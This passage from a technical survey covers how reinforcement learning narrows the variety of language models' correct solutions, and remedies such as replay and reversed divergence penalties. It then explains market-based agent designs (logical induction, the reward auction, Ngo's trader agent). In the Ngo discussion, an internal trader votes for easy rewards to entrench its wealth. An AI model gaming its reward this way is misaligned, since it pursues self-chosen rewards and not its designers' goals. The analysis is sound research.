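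Chen and colleagues argue that this loss can hide real gains. Their trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, though it lost a larger number that the original had solved. Some of the gains may be luck, since a problem with a success rate of 0.2% would go unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. When they trained only on problems with no right answers among the latest eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on two difficult test sets.

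This shows that the training method doesn't have to reduce pass@256. It is less clear whether the model learned anything new. With no right answers to reinforce, training could only make the sampled wrong answers less probable, which leaves more probability for solutions the model already had some chance of writing. If a solution's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, "new" and "more probable" may describe the same change.

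### Solutions that the model no longer starts

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) counted the solutions directly. It used Countdown, the number puzzle from the start of this section, because a program can list every solution to it. A model with 3 billion parameters wrote 320 answers to each of 150 puzzles at different stages of training.

| Training step | Right at one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Share of all solutions found |
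|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The early rise mostly reflects the model learning to write answers in the right format. After step 50, the share of solutions it found fell by two thirds. At the end, it could still solve 64% of the puzzles it had solved by step 50, but it wrote only 31% of the individual solutions again.

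Zhou and Li then asked whether the model had lost the ability to carry out these solutions or had just stopped starting them. They split the probability of a solution into two factors:

probability of solving it this way = probability of the opening × probability of finishing correctly from there

An opening is a solution's first number and operation, such as "4 ×". For openings that the trained model rarely chose, it produced a correct solution starting that way in only 1.8% of attempts. This rose to 21.2% when Zhou and Li supplied the opening. At step 50, the rate with the opening supplied had been 11.3%, so the model had become better at finishing solutions that it now rarely began. A second training run, with GRPO, showed a similar but smaller increase, from 10.4% to 18.8%.

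This is good evidence that the model can still produce many of the lost solutions, but with lower probability. It also suggests a repair that takes little compute. Zhou and Li averaged the late layers of a trained model with the same layers from step 50, and the resulting model found 37% more solutions without losing accuracy on a single attempt. Asking for a different method in the prompt did not help. On longer mathematics problems, finishing correctly also became a bottleneck, though the opening still mattered more.

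### Practising each solution equally

D'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a test covering five kinds of task with many correct answers, such as colouring a graph or planning a meal from a list of ingredients. Its checker identifies whether an answer is correct and which solution it uses. Their main measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. If 98% of a model's correct answers to a problem used one solution and 2% used another, this chance would be about 4%.

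When a model with 3 billion parameters was trained by three methods on each of the five tasks, this measure fell in 14 of the 15 cases. On a programming task, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterward.

Their remedy is *replay*. The first time the model finds a solution to a training problem, the system stores one example of it, up to a limit of 16 per problem. It then keeps training the model on all the stored solutions equally, however often the model finds each one. In the softmax model, replay adds this to the score of a stored solution:

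rate of change from replay = λ × (1/k − p)

where k is the number of stored solutions and λ is the strength of replay. As p falls towards zero, this approaches λ/k, whereas the ordinary update approaches zero. D'Aliberti and colleagues prove that a stored solution can't vanish in this model. If the system has stored four solutions, training settles with a probability of 25% on each.

Replay can't help a solution that the model never finds. Under their settings, the model writes 128 answers in total to each training problem. A solution that stayed at a probability of 0.01 would have a 72% chance of appearing at least once, but one at 0.001 would have only a 12% chance. Replay would make a solution that didn't appear even less probable, because it would shift probability to the stored solutions.

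The measured effect was large. These are averages over the five tasks for a small model, with replay added to Dr. GRPO.

| Training | Solved within 8 attempts | Chance that two correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44% | 0.4% |
| Ordinary, 50% more steps | 43% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary, 50% more answers per group | 44% | 0.8% |
| Replay of the first solution found | 71% | 22% |
| Replay of every solution found | 75–80% | 37–38% |

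More sampling had almost no effect, as expected from the equations for the average update. Replaying one solution per problem gave more than half of the improvement in variety, so replay must do more than balance the solutions. One likely reason is that only about 16% of the ordinary groups contained both right and wrong answers. The model learned nothing from the other groups, while replay gives it something to learn from at every visit. Replay increased the total running time by about 1%.

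Leading models also produce very few different solutions to each problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, wrote eight answers to each of 128 graph-colouring problems. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. D'Aliberti and colleagues could not compare the model with a version from before its reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that this training caused the lack of variety.

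### How the remedies compare

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the usual penalty uses relative entropy in the wrong direction. It is averaged over the answers that the trained model writes, so solutions that this model has stopped writing have little effect on it. If a solution with a probability of 10% disappears completely and the others share its probability in proportion, the penalty is only 0.105 nats. If the penalty is averaged over the original model's answers instead, it reaches 0.60 nats when the solution's probability falls to one in 10,000, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

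Li, Galhotra and Cardie note that the model with the best possible balance between reward and the usual penalty would keep all correct answers in their original proportions. The loss of rare correct answers must therefore come at least partly from how training moves towards that balance.

Li, Zhou and colleagues apply their penalty only to problems that the original model already solves reliably, and they estimate it from answers that model wrote before training, so in practice their method is close to replay. Li, Galhotra and Cardie also store correct answers from the original model, but they train on an answer only when it has become less probable than it was originally. Chen and colleagues concentrate training on problems that the model has rarely or never solved. The table shows one result for each method, giving success with one attempt and with many.

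| Remedy | Test | Original model | Ordinary GRPO | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different penalty | Database queries, 1 and 16 attempts | 42.4%, 75.0% | 58.5%, 67.7% | 62.8%, 72.4% |
| Replay of suppressed answers | Six mathematics sets, 1 and 8 attempts | 36.7%, 59.9% | 37.9%, 60.2% | 41.2%, 61.1% |
| Focus on unsolved problems | 500 mathematics problems, 1 and 256 attempts | 64.5%, 96.2% | 77.5%, 93.0% | 75.6%, 96.6% |

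The models and tests differ, so these figures don't show which method is best. The penalty averaged over the original model's answers recovered about two thirds of what ordinary training had lost at 16 attempts, but the usual penalty scored 71.8%, which is nearly as good. The direction of the penalty mattered much more on tasks outside the training data. After training on database queries, the model's average on mathematics fell from 60.4% to 48.5% with the usual penalty, but was 61.0% with the other penalty.

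When Li, Galhotra and Cardie tried the different penalty on a smaller model, the success rate within eight attempts was 58.1%, slightly below the 60.2% for ordinary GRPO. They also tested their own method with replay always on. This kept the answers more varied but reduced success on a single attempt from 41.2% to 38.5%, because the model stayed too close to its starting point.

Other methods change how much credit each correct answer gets. Sinha and colleagues divide an answer's reward by the share of the group that used the same solution. If 12 of 16 answers use one correct solution and one uses another, the single answer gets 12 times the reward of each of the 12, so both solutions earn the same total. Lochab and colleagues instead add a penalty for uneven use of the correct solutions, which improved the success rate within 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points on a set of contest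 problems. Both methods can act only on solutions that appear in the group, and a solution with a probability of 0.01 usually doesn't appear among 16 answers. In tests by d'Aliberti and colleagues, replay produced more accurate and more varied answers on average than Lochab and colleagues' method and seven others.

Making a model's output more random overall is a poor substitute for any of these. Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on two sizes of model, with one run each, and found that the models with the most random output were not consistently the most accurate. One method removed nearly all the randomness early in training, yet its models still solved 61% and 71% of the mathematics problems at the first attempt. Yu and colleagues also found more randomness in wrong answers than in right ones. Rewarding randomness may therefore preserve a variety of mistakes while the model's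 correct solutions still narrow to one.

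## Agents built as markets of hypotheses

Replay lets a language model keep practising solutions it has already found. Some designs from agent foundations, the mathematical study of how idealised agents could reason and decide, go further and give every hypothesis on an endless list some chance of influence. Each hypothesis has a budget, which it uses to bet on the agent's beliefs or to bid for control of the agent's choices.

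### Prices for mathematical claims

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues designed such a market for beliefs about mathematics. Someone who knows how to compute a distant digit of π, but hasn't done so, is uncertain about a digit that the axioms already determine. Ordinary probability theory can't describe this uncertainty, because it requires anyone who is sure of the axioms to be sure of all their consequences.

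The market sells shares in every sentence of a formal language. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so its price serves as a probability. A theorem prover slowly publishes proofs. Each trader is a program that takes the prices as input and outputs trades, and it is *efficiently computable* if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days. A trader can profit without determining whether a sentence is true. If a share in a sentence costs 40 cents and a share in its negation costs 30 cents, buying both for 70 cents guarantees a payout of $1.

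A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, across every assignment of truth values that the published proofs haven't ruled out. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, explains that this makes the prices sensible because, if they kept failing to reflect a pattern that an efficient program could recognise, a trader could use that pattern to make unlimited money.

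### How poor traders get in

The algorithm goes through a list of all efficiently computable traders and admits the k-th trader on day k. It can't know how much a good trader might lose before it starts to profit, so it runs a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b. It then multiplies the trades of each copy by a fixed weight:

weight of trader k's copy with budget b = 2^−(k+b)

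Each day, the algorithm adds up these trades and looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Suppose the first trader on the list assigns a sentence a probability of 0.9, the second assigns it 0.4, and each buys or sells shares in proportion to the gap between its estimate and the price. The first trader's copies have twice the total weight of the second's, so their trades cancel at a price of (2 × 0.9 + 0.4) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.73. The price is a weighted average of the traders' estimates, as in a market of Kelly bettors.

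A copy stops trading for good once the trader's losses reach that copy's budget. A loss of $1 leaves half of the trader's original weight, and a loss of $2 leaves a quarter. An accurate trader can also lose weight this way, because the algorithm counts unproven shares at their lowest possible value. If the trader pays 60 cents each for ten shares in unproved sentences, its possible loss is $6. Its copies with budgets of up to $6 drop out, which leaves one sixty-fourth of its weight, and they don't return when the proofs arrive. But the list also contains more cautious versions of the same trader, which buy fewer shares at a time.

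Garrabrant and colleagues limit the combined trader's gain to 2^−n on day n, so its total gain is always below $1. The copies can never lose more than their budgets, and the sum of all budgets times their weights is $2. One copy's weighted gain must therefore be below $3, or else the combined trader would have gained more than $1 even if every other copy had lost everything. This gives

gain of trader k's copy with budget b < 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars

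If a trader could exploit the market, a copy of it with a large enough budget would also exploit it. This bound rules that out, so no trader can exploit the market.

The bound also shows how long prices can stay wrong. Suppose the market keeps pricing a class of theorems at 90 cents, the twentieth trader recognises these theorems, and a proof of each appears within a day. The trader's copy with a $1 budget can gain at most about $6.3 million. If it buys one share a day, it earns 10 cents a day, so the bound allows the mistake to last for 172,000 years. If it reinvests everything, its money grows by 11% a day and reaches the limit in about 150 days. A trader with a tiny weight therefore grows fast only if it reinvests, as in an asset market, and if proofs arrive quickly enough to release its money.

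Most useful traders would be much further down the list. If the list were ordered by program length, a 20-bit program might be about the millionth trader. Solomonoff's mixture would give it a weight of about one in a million. In Garrabrant and colleagues' scheme, it would join on day one million with a weight of about 2^−1,000,000, and even with daily reinvestment the bound would allow the same mistake to last for another 18,000 years. They chose these weights for clarity rather than speed. Other weights would also work, as long as the combined trader's possible losses stayed finite.

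Small bets can also stop the price of a sentence from falling to zero. Suppose nobody can ever disprove a sentence, but its price falls towards zero. A trader could spend up to 50 cents on one share once the price is below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another once it is below 25 cents, and so on. It would spend no more than $1 in total but collect unlimited shares that might each be worth $1. The market is built so that no trader can do this, so the price must stay above some positive level. When the sentences describe observations rather than mathematics, a similar argument shows that the final prices give every sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives it.

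### Sentences about their own price

The prices can also affect what is true. An example is the sentence "The price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents." At 70 cents the sentence is true and buyers gain 30 cents per share, while at 80 cents or more it is false and sellers gain the whole price. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, there might be no price at which the trades cancelled. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require every trade to change continuously with the prices, which guarantees that suitable prices exist.

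"Logical Induction" considers a series of sentences, one for each day, each stating that its own price that day is below 80 cents. It proves that the price converges to 80 cents over the series. On any given day the price is either slightly above 80 cents, which makes the sentence false, or slightly below, which makes it true, but no efficient trader can predict which well enough to profit. The proportion of true sentences keeps returning to about 80%. Bob, who falsifies every prediction he sees, corresponds to a threshold of 50 cents.

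If the sentence is instead true exactly when its price is *above* 50 cents, prices near zero and near $1 are both self-fulfilling, and the definition of a logical inductor allows either. The algorithm uses the first acceptable prices it finds, so its search order could determine which sentences become true.

### No deadline for good prices

These guarantees apply only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if someone set all of a logical inductor's prices for day 23 to zero, it would still be a logical inductor. The same is true for any finite number of days, so the definition by itself doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day.

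They also prove that no program can calculate how long the price of each theorem will take to get close to $1. With such a program, we could decide whether any sentence is provable by waiting until the calculated time and checking its price, and logicians proved long ago that no program can decide this in general. For the specific algorithm, the bound on each trader's gain gives more information about timing, but the times are usually enormous.

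### Bidding for control of a decision

An agent could try to use a logical inductor's prices to choose its actions. But nobody finds out what reward the rejected options would have given, so bets about them may never be settled. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids such bets by defining a reward only for the option the agent chooses.

On each round, every hypothesis recommends one of the available options and promises a reward between zero and one. The hypotheses then take part in an auction:

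bid = hypothesis's promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller

winner's new wealth = old wealth + allowance + reward − bid

every other hypothesis's new wealth = old wealth + allowance

The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts its bid as an estimate of the reward. All hypotheses start with nothing. The *allowance* is a small payment that each one receives on every round, regardless of its record. For hypothesis i on round n, the main example is

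allowance = 1 ÷ (n × i²)

We can test this on the seller who always charged 10. If we divide revenue by 100 and ignore random variation in sales, the high price earns 0.20 and the low price earns 0.68. Suppose the first three hypotheses recommend the high price and promise 0.20, while the fourth recommends the low price and correctly promises 0.68.

| Round | Wealth of the correct hypothesis | Its bid | Highest rival bid | Reward |
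|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 14 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.684 | 0.680 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The correct hypothesis spends all its savings on round 15 and gets back more than three times as much. After that, it has enough to bid what it promises, so it keeps control. When the same seller used Bayes' rule instead, it never tried the low price.

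### Why every promising hypothesis gets tested

Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent *boundedly rational* if it meets two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more reward than the agent estimates, the agent must test it infinitely often, and the total amount by which the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises must grow without limit. The agent can therefore ignore a hypothesis's higher promise only if the hypothesis has overpromised in past tests.

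The auction meets the second requirement because each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity. If the agent stopped testing a hypothesis, the hypothesis's wealth would eventually pass one, the largest possible promise. It could then bid as much as it promised and would win the next time its promise was the highest. A hypothesis therefore stays shut out only if it keeps losing its allowances in failed tests.

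The first requirement holds because money enters the auction only through allowances and rewards. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, which grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the average overestimate is at most about 0.012.

The example allowance gives very little to hypotheses further down the list. If the correct hypothesis were in tenth place, it would need about 272 million rounds to save enough to outbid 0.20, and about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to outbid 0.50. The theory also permits allowances of 1 ÷ (√n × i²), which shrink more slowly. The table compares the two. Its middle row assumes that the correct hypothesis already has control and bids 0.68, while a useless hypothesis in fifth place always promises 1 and earns nothing.

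| | Allowance 1 ÷ (n × i²) | Allowance 1 ÷ (√n × i²) |
|---|---|---|
| First test of a correct hypothesis in tenth place, against a bid of 0.20 | Round 272 million | Round 116 |
| Tests of the useless hypothesis in the first million rounds | 0 | 117 |
| Limit on the average overestimate over 1,000 rounds | 0.012 | 0.10 |

Larger allowances give unknown hypotheses an earlier chance, including wrong ones. Setting a minimum probability for each learner in a bandit algorithm has a similar drawback.

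The allowances also rescue hypotheses that have been unlucky. If an option pays one or nothing with equal probability, a hypothesis that promises exactly 0.5 breaks even on average and may lose its savings by chance, but it can always save up again. One that promises slightly less than 0.5 makes a profit on average, so it eventually becomes rich enough to keep the agent's estimate at least that high. Oesterheld and colleagues use such hypotheses to prove that the agent learns to earn at least the average value of a lottery, if that average is easy to compute.

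The agent has to use somewhat more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute what the agent was about to choose, recommend something else and promise a reward of one, and the agent would never test that promise. The auction needs only slightly more time, because it considers finitely many hypotheses each round and can add new ones very slowly.

### Being right only when in control

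Because the auction scores a hypothesis only on rounds that it controls, it can reward one that is merely accurate when dominant. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the rewards depend on the probability p that the agent chooses option A:

reward for A = 0.25 + 0.5 × p

reward for B = reward for A + 0.25 × p

An agent that always chooses A earns 0.75, and one that always chooses B earns 0.25. But the first agent has a regret of 0.25 per round, because B would have earned 1.00 at the same p, while the second has no regret. A bandit algorithm that minimised regret would therefore choose B and earn less.

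In the auction, a hypothesis that recommends A and promises a reward of 0.75 is right whenever it wins, so the agent learns to choose A. A would be worth only 0.25 while B has control, but the hypothesis isn't scored on that value. This protects the hypothesis only if the reward responds immediately to which option has control. If the reward depended on the agent's last hundred choices, a single test would make the hypothesis look wrong.

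Infinitely many tests can also be unrepresentative. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents playing each other can settle close to almost any outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves with a fixed action. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player might earn 0.6 if both cooperate, 0.2 if both defect, and 1 for defecting while the other cooperates. The agents can cooperate nearly all the time and test defection only on rare rounds when the opponent also defects. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for defecting then earns 0.2 in every test, although it would have earned 1 on almost any other round. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately schedule the tests this way for their proof. The auction might not do the same, but the two requirements don't prevent it.

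### When traders also decide what counts as reward

In both designs so far, something outside the market determines who was right. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has sketched an agent without this restriction. Its internal traders bet on what the agent will observe, bid to control its actions for a number of steps, and vote on which outcomes earn reward. They make money from accurate predictions and from actions that lead to reward, and pay for bids, votes and computing time. Traders with similar computations can merge to save money. Ngo calls the model messy, and it has no theorems.

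One participant in the discussion that followed objected that a trader could become rich, vote for a reward it finds easy to get, and keep collecting it. Ngo replied that other traders would notice the easy reward and bid more for control of the agent's actions. To keep making money, the rich trader would have to reward something only it could do, which is much harder.

The objector answered that the rich trader doesn't need to keep making money. Suppose it has 90% of the wealth and votes for a task that every trader can do perfectly for a reward of 1. Competition raises the price of control to about 1, so nobody makes a profit and the rich trader keeps its 90%. Ngo's argument explains why the trader's wealth would stop growing, but not why it would shrink. A trader with a better idea of what to reward would stay poor, much as the bank's conditionally accurate model stayed at one in a million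 while its forecasts matched the dominant model's.

Ngo also suggested that spending more on votes should bring diminishing returns, for example through *quadratic voting*, where the cost of votes is the square of their number. Suppose one trader has 99% of the money and 100 others share the rest equally. If everyone spends everything, the rich trader casts slightly fewer votes than the others combined. But if a single trader has the remaining 1%, the rich trader casts about ten times as many votes as the other. The rule also fails if a rich trader can divide its money among many copies of itself. The objector thought diminishing returns would help but also slow down good new ideas.

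Predictions give poorer traders another source of income. Ngo considered whether a rich trader could cut off this income by keeping the agent somewhere dull, where everything is easy to predict. Most other traders would vote against that outcome, so the strategy would work only if one trader already had a large share of the wealth. Someone else in the discussion suggested that a trader that controls actions could instead create chaos that only it can predict and profit from its predictions, much as Alice and Bob profit from bets on their own votes.

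The objector saw only two real solutions, making the agent explore at random or giving money to other traders at random, and disliked both. Suppose the agent takes 1% of everyone's wealth each round and divides it equally among 100 traders. A rich trader that only breaks even would fall from 99% of the wealth to about 50% in 70 rounds. But the tax also weakens a trader that deserves its wealth. If one trader gains 0.082 nats per round on all the others, like the trader who knew the probability was 0.7, the others together still keep about an eighth of the wealth permanently.

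Redistribution also can't determine which reward is right. The correct seller's hypothesis won because customers bought more at the low price, whereas in Ngo's model the traders' votes decide what counts as success. The objector argued that real learning has a reward that the traders can't change. Ngo preferred to model this as a subsidy for certain traders, such as a trader that represents a person's inborn concern for social status. The subsidy gives these traders a steady income that doesn't depend on the votes, but the designer has to choose whom to subsidise.

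Ngo accepted that the problem can't be eliminated, because an agent could always come to expect severe punishment for exploring. Ngo compared the problem to people joining a cult and then looking for evidence that the cult is right.

### Tests that cannot be undone

A logical inductor tests traders only through their bets, so a bad trader can only distort some prices. This is safe as long as nobody acts on those prices. If a machine used them to decide whether a reactor design was sound, one day of distorted prices could cause a disaster, even though the long-run guarantee would still hold.

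The auction tests a hypothesis by acting on its recommendation. With the larger allowances, the useless hypothesis in fifth place first gains control on round 86. The seller loses one period's revenue if the hypothesis recommends a price at which nobody buys, but if the recommendation bankrupts the business, the seller never gets to use what it has learned. The smaller allowances would delay this test until about round 13.6 million, but would not prevent it.

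An agent could even meet both of Oesterheld and colleagues' requirements after such a disaster. If every option gives zero reward, hypotheses that predict more fail their tests, and the agent's estimates fall to zero and no longer exceed its rewards on average. The theory concerns only the reward for the current decision, so it doesn't penalise a choice that ruins all later ones. Extending the auction to long-term plans is a much harder problem.

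Random exploration has the same weakness. If an agent picks one of ten options at random on 1% of rounds, and one of the ten is fatal, it has a 63% chance of choosing that option within 1,000 rounds. Exploring less and less often doesn't solve this if the agent still tries every option infinitely often. A designer could block dangerous options before the auction with a safety check like the one Bengio and colleagues tested. But if the check blocked a safe option by mistake, a hypothesis that correctly recommended it would never be tested, however much allowance it had saved.
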